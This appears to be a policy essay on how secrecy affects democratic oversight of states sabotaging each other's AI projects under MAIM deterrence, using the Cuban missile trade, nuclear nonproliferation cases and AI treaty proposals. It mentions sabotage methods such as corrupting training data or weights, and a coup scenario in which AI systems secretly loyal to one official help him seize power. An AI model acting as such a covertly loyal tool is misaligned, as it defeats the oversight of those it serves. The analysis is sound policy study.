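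Governments can state their fears in public. In September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky 2026, *We're all going to die?*). The minister was complaining rather than threatening sabotage, but a government could publish its red lines in the same way and keep only its methods secret. Its policy would then be a shallow secret, which citizens would know about and could debate.

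But *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends attacks that are easy to mistake for accidents. Training runs have unpredictable results even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover, and the paper suggests making processors fail more often. Such attacks would cause little diplomatic trouble, but if the victim's engineers blame faulty hardware, the sabotage delays the project without deterring the next one.

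Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early acts of sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. That may be true of the general risk, but a particular attack can warn the target only if the target recognises it as sabotage. The attacking state's officials would have to choose between warning the target and hiding the attack completely. Hiding it is safer for them personally, because then not even the target's government can accuse them.

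### Mistakes that nobody can correct

MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than American ones. American analysts could also overestimate China's progress, for example by seeing it stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was close to superintelligence.

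False alarms could be common even if the analysts were good. Suppose state A's intelligence service watches 20 projects in state B, only one of which is a real bid for dominance. The service has a 90% chance of flagging the real bid, but also flags 10% of the harmless projects. On average it will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the projects it flags will be harmless.

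If the service then sabotages every project it flags and no superintelligence appears, officials can count each attack as a success, because a harmless project they wrecked looks the same as a dangerous one they stopped. B's government may know which projects were harmless, but it won't publish the proof if it is hiding the attacks from its public. The service could therefore go on misjudging harmless projects for years. An outside reviewer could help by comparing the analysts' predictions with what B's company was building.

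Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging inspections. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers an uncontrolled race. But inspections require an agreement, and until one exists, A would be acting on secret intelligence.

A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its progress. AI Frontiers predicts that rivals will spread false information to make themselves look less advanced than they are. A democratic government could not easily do this without misleading its own citizens, since foreign analysts read the same newspapers they do. Voters might then oppose AI safety rules because they believed powerful systems were still many years away.

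### Red lines and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that no event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A company can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and that some ambiguity is useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

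But ambiguity about what would trigger sabotage leaves A's voters uncertain as well as B. Fully automated AI research is a trigger specific enough for a parliament to debate, but the debate would raise an awkward question about A's own companies, because Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI developers plan to automate their research. If A's parliament called this a reason to sabotage a company in B, B could use the same reason to justify sabotaging a company in A.

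The risk of retaliation might stop a state from carrying out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If they carried out the threat anyway, Chinese and American citizens would face a danger that neither had accepted.

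Governments may also hide threats of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that negotiating with China under such a threat could look weak at home, like giving in to blackmail. An American president who thought a settlement was wise might therefore slow the country's AI projects because of the threat but tell the public the reason was safety. Even without an attack, voters would not know that a foreign government had changed their country's policy.

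Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative in which the United States refuses to accept MAIM and instead threatens massive retaliation, protects its data centres, and makes its progress hard for rivals to judge. The public would then face the risk of a larger war while knowing less about the technology at stake. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became too secure for cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on military strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable. A government couldn't hide a missile strike on a data centre, so the public would learn about the conflict only once it had become much harder to stop.

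### Justifying sabotage at home

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage AI projects is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a state seeking total power. They expect that once officials grasp the danger of superintelligence, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage "diplomatically and domestically".

If they are right, governments have much less reason to keep the policy secret, as the survey experiments also suggested. A government could put a sabotage law to the legislature and still hide its access to B's computers and the timing of an attack.

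If supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are wrong to assume that the public would approve of sabotage, the strategy might depend on keeping voters uninformed. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people now see training an AI model as normal and attacking a data centre as unacceptable. That could change after a frightening accident or an obvious leap in a rival's abilities, but a government might want to act sooner. Supporters who assume public approval when they argue that the threat is credible can't consistently treat the public as an obstacle when someone proposes a vote.

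To justify the sabotage, A's government would also have to show that B's project was dangerous, probably using intelligence that it wanted to protect. It could show the evidence to a legislative committee, but the members might have trouble judging it. A case that convinced A's voters might do nothing to calm B's voters, who would hear that a foreign power had destroyed a local company's work because of what it might later become.

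### Do the findings about secret wars apply?

Schuessler points out in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that great powers fight secretly where they can tolerate losing. This is a serious problem for applying Carson's theory to AI, because the theory requires both sides to think a major war would be worse than losing the local one, while MAIM assumes that they can't tolerate losing over AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks a rival's project has a 40% chance of leading to domination, considers domination half as bad as a major war, and could certainly stop the project by attacking it. The leader would accept a risk of war of up to 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If losing were only 2% as bad as a major war, as it might be in a distant proxy conflict, the limit would be 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8%. A leader willing to run a 20% risk of war might still prefer to act secretly, but would have much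 less reason to stop if secrecy failed.

The stakes would probably rise over time. B could tolerate a delay to a single model, so the early stages of a conflict might resemble the air war over Korea. If one side seemed close to automating AI research, the conflict would resemble a war over something neither side could give up. Evidence from Korea would therefore be least useful for understanding the most dangerous stage.

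Whether a state would go to war over a rival's AI depends on what its leaders believe about AI, as well as on what AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would readily start a preventive war, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be an extreme step. But Rendall and his co-authors think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

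Secrecy could also confuse the governments themselves. In Korea both governments knew what they were hiding, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, and secrecy would increase the risk of war, which its defenders want it to reduce.

The size of the task also affects how easily it can be kept secret, as it did in Korea. A could perhaps hide the sabotage of one training run, but AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. Stopping them all, and doing so again after they recovered, would be much harder to hide. Secret sabotage therefore suits a government that wants a few months' delay better than one that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

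### Companies as keepers of the secret

The Soviet pilots in Korea were under military discipline, but the people who noticed sabotage of an AI project would be engineers who could resign, talk to friends or join a competitor. B's government would need their silence, and would have to explain why to at least some of them.

Disclosure rules that protect investors also make sabotage harder to keep secret. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. If a government used a power like this to hide sabotage, investors would trade the company's shares without knowing why its model was late. The company would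 also be taking part in the tacit collusion, and might expect favours in return.

A company could also hide sabotage from its government to avoid looking careless, or blame a foreign power for its own mistakes. Because sabotage can look like malfunction, officials would often depend on the company's account. An independent technical investigation would help, but more people would learn the secret.

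Sabotage might also harm customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that saboteurs could tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They would intend the model to perform poorly, but nobody can be sure that a corrupted model will fail only in harmless ways. If B's company released it without noticing the defect, hospitals and banks might rely on it. A's officials would know about the defect but could not warn anyone without admitting the sabotage.

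### Decisions that outrun review

Analysts disagree about how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a rival might have only days or weeks to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. The time available largely determines which kinds of oversight are possible.

| Time from automated research to superintelligence | What a legislature could still do |
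|---|---|
| Two weeks | Hear from officials within 48 hours, but probably not debate or change the policy |
| Eight months | See a restricted covert action finding after 180 days, with about two months left to act |
| Three years | Hold an election, replace members of the government and cut off money |

The middle row assumes that the president signs the finding on the first day. If the process took only two weeks, retrospective accountability would come after the outcome was settled and perhaps irreversible.

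Officials could not prepare an attack from scratch in two weeks. Hackers need access to the target beforehand, and someone has to choose the targets and write the orders. A legislature could review those preparations over months, set the conditions for an attack, and decide who must agree to it. Officials could argue that the short time for a final decision requires them to act without oversight, but the shorter that time is, the more important it is to complete the review before a crisis.

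### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A secret conflict could also change who holds power inside a democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, considers AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The danger comes when only a few people have such systems, because if many people had them, they could check one another.

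Forethought expects access to the most advanced AI to narrow. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the leading projects, and governments may merge those that remain. Within each project, most staff won't be able to use the most dangerous abilities, but a head of state or military leader could demand access on national security grounds. As AI replaces human researchers, fewer people will be left who could refuse an order or alert the public.

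In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government launches a single national AI project in 2030. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has them build military systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

A secret conflict could speed up this concentration. If foreign agents had sabotaged a training run, limiting access to a few trusted people would be a sensible precaution, and so might moving several companies' work into one protected government project. Forethought notes that crises tend to reduce scrutiny. In a secret crisis, unlike an open one, citizens can't argue about whether emergency powers are still necessary, because they don't know that officials are claiming them.

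Attacking a rival creates the same problem. A's intelligence service would want very capable hacking systems, available to a small team working in secret. The same systems could break into the computers of an opposition party or a court. A group with exclusive access could do damage without robots or a coup. Forethought also describes using AI to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards and to plan propaganda.

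If deterrence under MAIM works, it would keep every project from reaching such abilities, which would protect people from their own leaders as well as from foreign ones. But sabotage slows only the projects it hits. If A kept damaging B's projects while secretly continuing its own, A's leaders would gain power over B and over their own citizens. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

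The path from secret conflict to a seizure of power has many uncertain steps, and a scenario can't establish how likely they are. The possible harm is still large enough to justify some precautions, most of which would reveal little to a rival. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to advanced AI and building technical expertise in the legislature. A committee could also require records of who uses the most capable government systems and for what, since a foreign spy would learn little from knowing that the records existed.

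Governments may resist even modest openness. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI but chose not to publish it. This is a shallow secret, because outsiders know the framework exists and can ask for it, but they can't judge whether it would detect the abilities that Forethought worries about.

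### When disclosure could provoke an attack

The main argument against openness is that it could start the conflict it is meant to control. If one state's parliament learned that a national project was months from superintelligence, and the news leaked, a rival might strike before its chance disappeared. AI Frontiers describes how this fear could escalate, with each side wanting to attack first because it expects the other to. Such thinking has a precedent in the early 1960s, when, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

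Disclosing an attack could also encourage a race. If B's public learned that A had sabotaged a company, politicians might promise to spend whatever it took to overtake A. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to build superintelligence, but think it might feel forced to do so if the idea of a race took hold.

Secrecy can also encourage an AI race. Rendall and colleagues note that groups with privileged information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before, and they trace much of the lobbying for an AI race to the technology industry. A company that wants subsidies can say that a rival state is about to win, and voters can't check the claim if the evidence is classified. A published account of what the rival's projects could and could not do might calm the public.

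The fear of provoking a strike is therefore a good reason to hide how close a project is to success, where its weaknesses are, and which foreign systems a government has entered. But it is a poor reason to hide the conditions under which the government would attack, because MAIM works only if rivals know them.

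## Evidence on whether secrecy helps or harms later agreements

Suppose that after three years of secretly sabotaging each other's AI projects, states A and B agree to stop. Their draft treaty lets each side inspect the other's data centres and limits how far companies may automate AI research. Voters who have never heard of the sabotage may see no reason to accept the inspections and limits. If they hear of it during the debate, they will learn that the ministers defending the treaty deceived them. Even a modest loss of support could defeat the treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one.

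But governments have sometimes kept quiet about violations to protect an agreement, and kept concessions secret to reach one. Some of these efforts seem to have worked.

### When silence protects an agreement

Most scholars of international rules have assumed that exposing a violation strengthens the rule, because other states can then punish the violator. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposure can also lead more states to break the rule. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns how many others cheat expects less disgrace if it cheats too. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns its neighbour is building a bomb wants one for protection.

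In their formal model, an enforcer such as the United States discovers a violation that other states can't see. If the enforcer reveals it, the violator must either give up its programme or accept punishment. If the enforcer hides it, a bystander state must decide whether to break the rule too, based only on its suspicions. The enforcer does best to hide the violation only if pressure would not stop the violator and the bystander would break the rule if it knew of the violation but not if it merely suspected one.

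Secrecy can backfire if bystanders realise that the enforcer keeps secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 70% chance of having no weapons programme, a 10% chance of having one it would abandon under pressure, and a 20% chance of having one it would keep. If the enforcer reveals everything, the bystander builds its own weapon only in the 20% of cases where it learns of a permanent programme. If the enforcer hides only permanent programmes, the chance that its silence conceals one is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. A bystander that would build a weapon only if that chance were above 50% now never builds one, so secrecy helps. But a bystander that would build one at anything above 20% now does so whenever the enforcer is silent, which is 90% of the time.

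Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, counting Iraq's twice, before and after 1990. The United States hid what it knew about five of them: those of Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq (before 1990). In each case, American officials thought the government would not give up its programme and that other countries might respond with programmes of their own. The United States publicised the other eight, including Brazil's, which officials did not expect to stop but which seemed unlikely to start an arms race. All 13 cases fit the theory, although Carnegie and Carson note that the United States had other reasons to protect Pakistan.

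### Israel, Pakistan and Iraq

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger thought it would be politically impossible for any Israeli prime minister to give it up. He wrote that July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that Arab states would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty or would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection, and that countries outside the region would decide the treaty was already failing.

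President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding in September 1969. Israel would not test or announce a nuclear weapon, and the United States would probably not press it to disarm. The following year, the *New York Times* reported that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb. The officials had expected leaks, and hoped to preserve enough doubt to delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

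No Arab state has built a nuclear weapon since. The silence may have helped, but those states also faced technical obstacles and outside pressure, and Israel later bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The documents are good evidence of why American officials kept quiet, but not of what Egypt would have done if Washington had spoken.

The study is also weaker evidence about democratic control than it first appears, because Carnegie and Carson count a programme as publicised if the United States told other governments about it privately. In South Korea's case, American officials quietly consulted potential nuclear suppliers and leaked some information to newspapers. The theory is mainly about which governments know of a violation. It gives an enforcer no reason to withhold information from its own legislature, except that legislators might leak it.

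Officials may instead have kept quiet because American law required sanctions against some countries that pursued nuclear weapons, so acknowledging a friendly country's programme could oblige the president to punish it. From 1985 Congress allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm the Afghan rebels. This weakened a condition that Congress had set, whatever its effect on the treaty.

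After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than most governments had known. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then gained stronger inspection powers. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that American concealment had contributed to the distrust behind this change. So governments that learn late about a hidden programme may demand better verification rather than abandon the agreement. But Iraq had just lost a war and could not refuse the inspectors.

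An AI agreement would meet some of the theory's conditions. Suppose A, B and ten other countries promise not to sabotage AI projects, and A discovers that one of them is still doing it. Carnegie and Carson expect a single violation to do the most damage when an agreement is new, as this one would be, and the other members might respond by breaking into that country's laboratories. But A would probably have less control over the information than the United States had in 1969. Private companies have made most of the first disclosures of hostile acts around AI, and one of them might reveal the sabotage. The members might also be nervous bystanders, because sabotage can look like a hardware fault, and every unexplained failure would give them reason for suspicion even if A stayed silent.

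### The Jupiter missiles and the Iran deal

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of the Soviet missiles. Kennedy publicly offered only to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. But that evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months if the Soviets kept the offer secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. The United States had removed the Jupiters from Turkey by the end of April 1963.

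Secrecy made the offer much easier for Kennedy. An open trade would have angered Turkey, which had not agreed to it, and other NATO allies might have feared that Washington would bargain away their defences too. It would also have made Kennedy look weak at home ten days before congressional elections. Robert Kennedy also had a personal reason to keep the trade secret. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow, he returned a Soviet letter that put the trade in writing and said that its publication could ruin his political career.

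Historians disagree about how much the secret offer mattered. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he learned of the offer. If so, it made the retreat easier for him to accept but did not cause it. Kennedy could not have known this on 27 October, when he had good reason to think war was close.

The secrecy also did harm that lasted much longer than the crisis. Only about nine American officials knew of the offer. Two of them, Dean Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured congressional committees in early 1963 that there had been no deal over Turkey. In December 1962 a magazine article by two journalists close to the president had accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting to appease the Soviets by trading away missile bases, although Kennedy had secretly done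 much the same thing.

Americans therefore came to believe that Khrushchev had backed down because Kennedy stood firm. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the secret had "misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies". Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, was apparently one of those misled. The historian Eric Alterman argued that Johnson consequently took the wrong lesson from Cuba into the Vietnam War. Johnson had many other reasons to fight in Vietnam, so it is hard to know whether the truth would have changed his decisions. But anyone who studied the crisis to learn how to settle the next one was relying on a false account. Former officials did not publicly acknowledge the private assurance until 1982. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide how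 explicit the trade had been.

The secret may even have helped the next agreement. In September 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Senators who believed Kennedy had forced Khrushchev to retreat had more reason to trust him as a negotiator than senators who knew about the Jupiters. If this swayed any votes, a good treaty gained support because senators who had to judge it were misled.

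Kennedy could withdraw the Jupiter missiles without a vote in Congress. The leaders of A and B could likewise order their intelligence services to stop attacking the other state, without telling their parliaments. The Jupiter trade is therefore a fairly good precedent for such a truce, but a poor one for a treaty with inspections, which would need new laws, money and the cooperation of private companies.

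The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is closer to such a treaty. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions, although neither the United States nor Israel had admitted to Stuxnet. The American public could understand the deal without an official account of the sabotage, because inspectors had documented Iran's enrichment for years. Similarly, A's government could justify limits on automated AI research by pointing to the public dangers of the technology. But it would find a ban on sabotage much harder to justify while denying that any had happened.

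The Iran deal also shows how fragile an agreement can be without broad support. President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The main American objections concerned its terms, so the withdrawal was not a result of secrecy. But a government that avoids a ratification vote to protect its secrets would leave its successor just as free to withdraw.

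### Secret talks and public approval

Voters may also object to how leaders negotiated an agreement. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick found that American adults generally disliked secrecy in security and economic agreements. Myrick then randomly varied the government's reason for secrecy. People found secrecy more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government was trying to avoid criticism at home.

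In a secret conflict over AI, all of these reasons could apply to the same talks. A's negotiators might want to protect the method they used to enter B's computers, expect B to walk out if the talks became public, and fear that A's voters would be furious about the sabotage. A's government would give the public the first two reasons and leave out the third. Voters could not tell which reason mattered most, so the experiment probably overstates how well they could distinguish acceptable secrecy from the kind they resent.

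*Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports that, in a survey experiment in Germany, a trade agreement negotiated without transparency was almost 16% less likely to win approval than an otherwise identical one negotiated openly. If that is a proportional fall, support of 60% would drop to about 50%. The experiment followed large protests against trade agreements that the European Union was negotiating with the United States and Canada. Germans reacted similarly to secretly negotiated environmental agreements, so the effect is not limited to trade.

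In Myrick's earlier experiments, success largely excused covert operations. It might excuse secret talks too, but a legislature votes on a treaty before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The people in the negotiation experiments judged only secrecy about the talks, whereas A's voters would learn of secret talks and a secret conflict at once. Their reaction could easily be worse than the German figure suggests, or milder if they were mostly relieved that the attacks were over.

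### The AI proposals of late 2026

Several governments were already trying to negotiate international rules for AI in late 2026. Their proposals would make AI companies disclose more about accidents, but none sets rules for governments that attack each other's AI projects.

| Proposal | Stage | Disclosure of incidents | Rule against states' attacks on AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Declaration of 9 November | Companies and governments to share information, with the details still open | None |
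| United Nations framework | Call for countries to begin talks | More transparency about serious incidents and near misses | None among the elements proposed |
| Manchester Compact | British aim for 2027 | Developers to report incidents quickly | None among the four guardrails |

The signatories of the Paris Call recognised the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies and governments, according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That list does not include the public, although the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might help an engineer who suspected that a government was hiding sabotage.

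The Dutch text lists nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Macron counted 18 heads of state and government by 23 November. But the day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States and China had not signed. These two countries are the most likely to fight a secret conflict over AI, so for now the declaration would do little to expose one.

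At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that countries agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres said greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He warned that AI could increase dangers in cyberspace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but he most wanted to hold the companies that build AI accountable. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to lead the negotiations.

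Britain's planned Manchester Compact goes furthest towards informing the public. One of the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) would have developers share what they know about the dangers of AI, so that citizens as well as governments learn of them. Britain hopes to reach the agreement during its presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The guardrails are still only headings, and a government could accept all four while sabotaging a foreign laboratory.

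Rules that require companies to report accidents might still expose some sabotage, because a company usually has to report an incident before anyone knows whether a bug, a criminal or a foreign state caused it. If B had joined a scheme with such rules, its company would have reported the ruined training run, and B's government might have had to share the report with other governments. The government could still have kept the report from voters, and a national security exemption would have let it keep the report from other governments too.

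A modest addition would be an annual public count of serious incidents at AI companies, including how many remained unexplained. Publishing it would not require accusing anyone, so it should create little pressure for revenge, but it would turn a deep secret into a shallow one. An opposition politician in B who saw that five large training runs had failed without explanation would know what to ask about.

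### Who would have to be told

A's negotiators would need to know what their own intelligence service had done, or they might promise that A had stopped something it was still doing. Diplomats are not always told. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, told the UN that the United States had no part in bombing raids on Cuban airfields, because he did not know that the CIA had organised them. The truth soon came out and damaged his credibility.

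B's security service would need some technical details. Hackers often leave hidden software in a network so that they can return. If B's engineers find A's software in a data centre a year after the treaty takes effect, they may not be able to tell whether A installed it before the treaty or broke its promise afterwards. A could prevent such a dispute by telling B about all its past intrusions, but that would reveal its methods.

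A could instead write a dated list of the intrusions and give B only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that A could not match with a different list later. If B later found something suspicious, A could reveal the list to show that the intrusion was old. A might cheat by listing systems it had not yet attacked, so B would want a limit on the length of the list and a deadline for removing every intrusion on it.

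Inspectors need to know enough about the past to judge whether a declaration is complete. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 without revealing that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors began to check its nuclear material but could examine the weapons programme properly only after President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it in 1993. His disclosure made South Africa's disarmament much more credible. The programme had already ended, though, and no foreign public had a reason to demand revenge for it.

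Inspectors can keep some of what they learn confidential. In a later book, Carnegie and Carson argue that states share more intelligence with international organisations that can protect it. An AI inspectorate could keep A's and B's accounts of the sabotage confidential and publish only whether the accounts agreed. Voters would then have to trust the inspectorate, which is easier if neither government controls it.

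Every legislator who votes on the treaty should be able to read a classified account of the conflict. Briefing only the eight leaders of Congress who receive restricted covert action findings would not be enough, because they can't ratify a treaty themselves. Before the US Senate voted on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, its intelligence committee studied how well the United States could detect Soviet cheating and gave senators a classified report. A similar report on AI would describe past sabotage by both sides and estimate how much of it the new inspections would have caught.

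Voters need less detail. They could judge the treaty if they knew that both countries had attacked AI projects, roughly how often, and what harm and retaliation had followed. They would not need the companies' names or the attackers' methods.

The timing of disclosure would matter more than the level of detail. In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer should reveal a violation when the violator is going to comply, because other states then have less reason to respond with violations of their own. The same reasoning favours disclosure when A and B sign their treaty. Each public would learn of the attacks and the plan to stop them at the same time, and politicians who wanted revenge would have to argue for breaking the settlement. No experiment has tested whether disclosure at that point would calm people.

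A and B could jointly disclose the attacks after they sign the treaty but before their legislatures vote on it. If they did so earlier and the talks then collapsed, people in both states would have a grievance and no agreement. If they waited until after ratification, legislators and voters would have accepted the treaty without knowing why it was necessary, and its opponents could fairly complain if the attacks later leaked.
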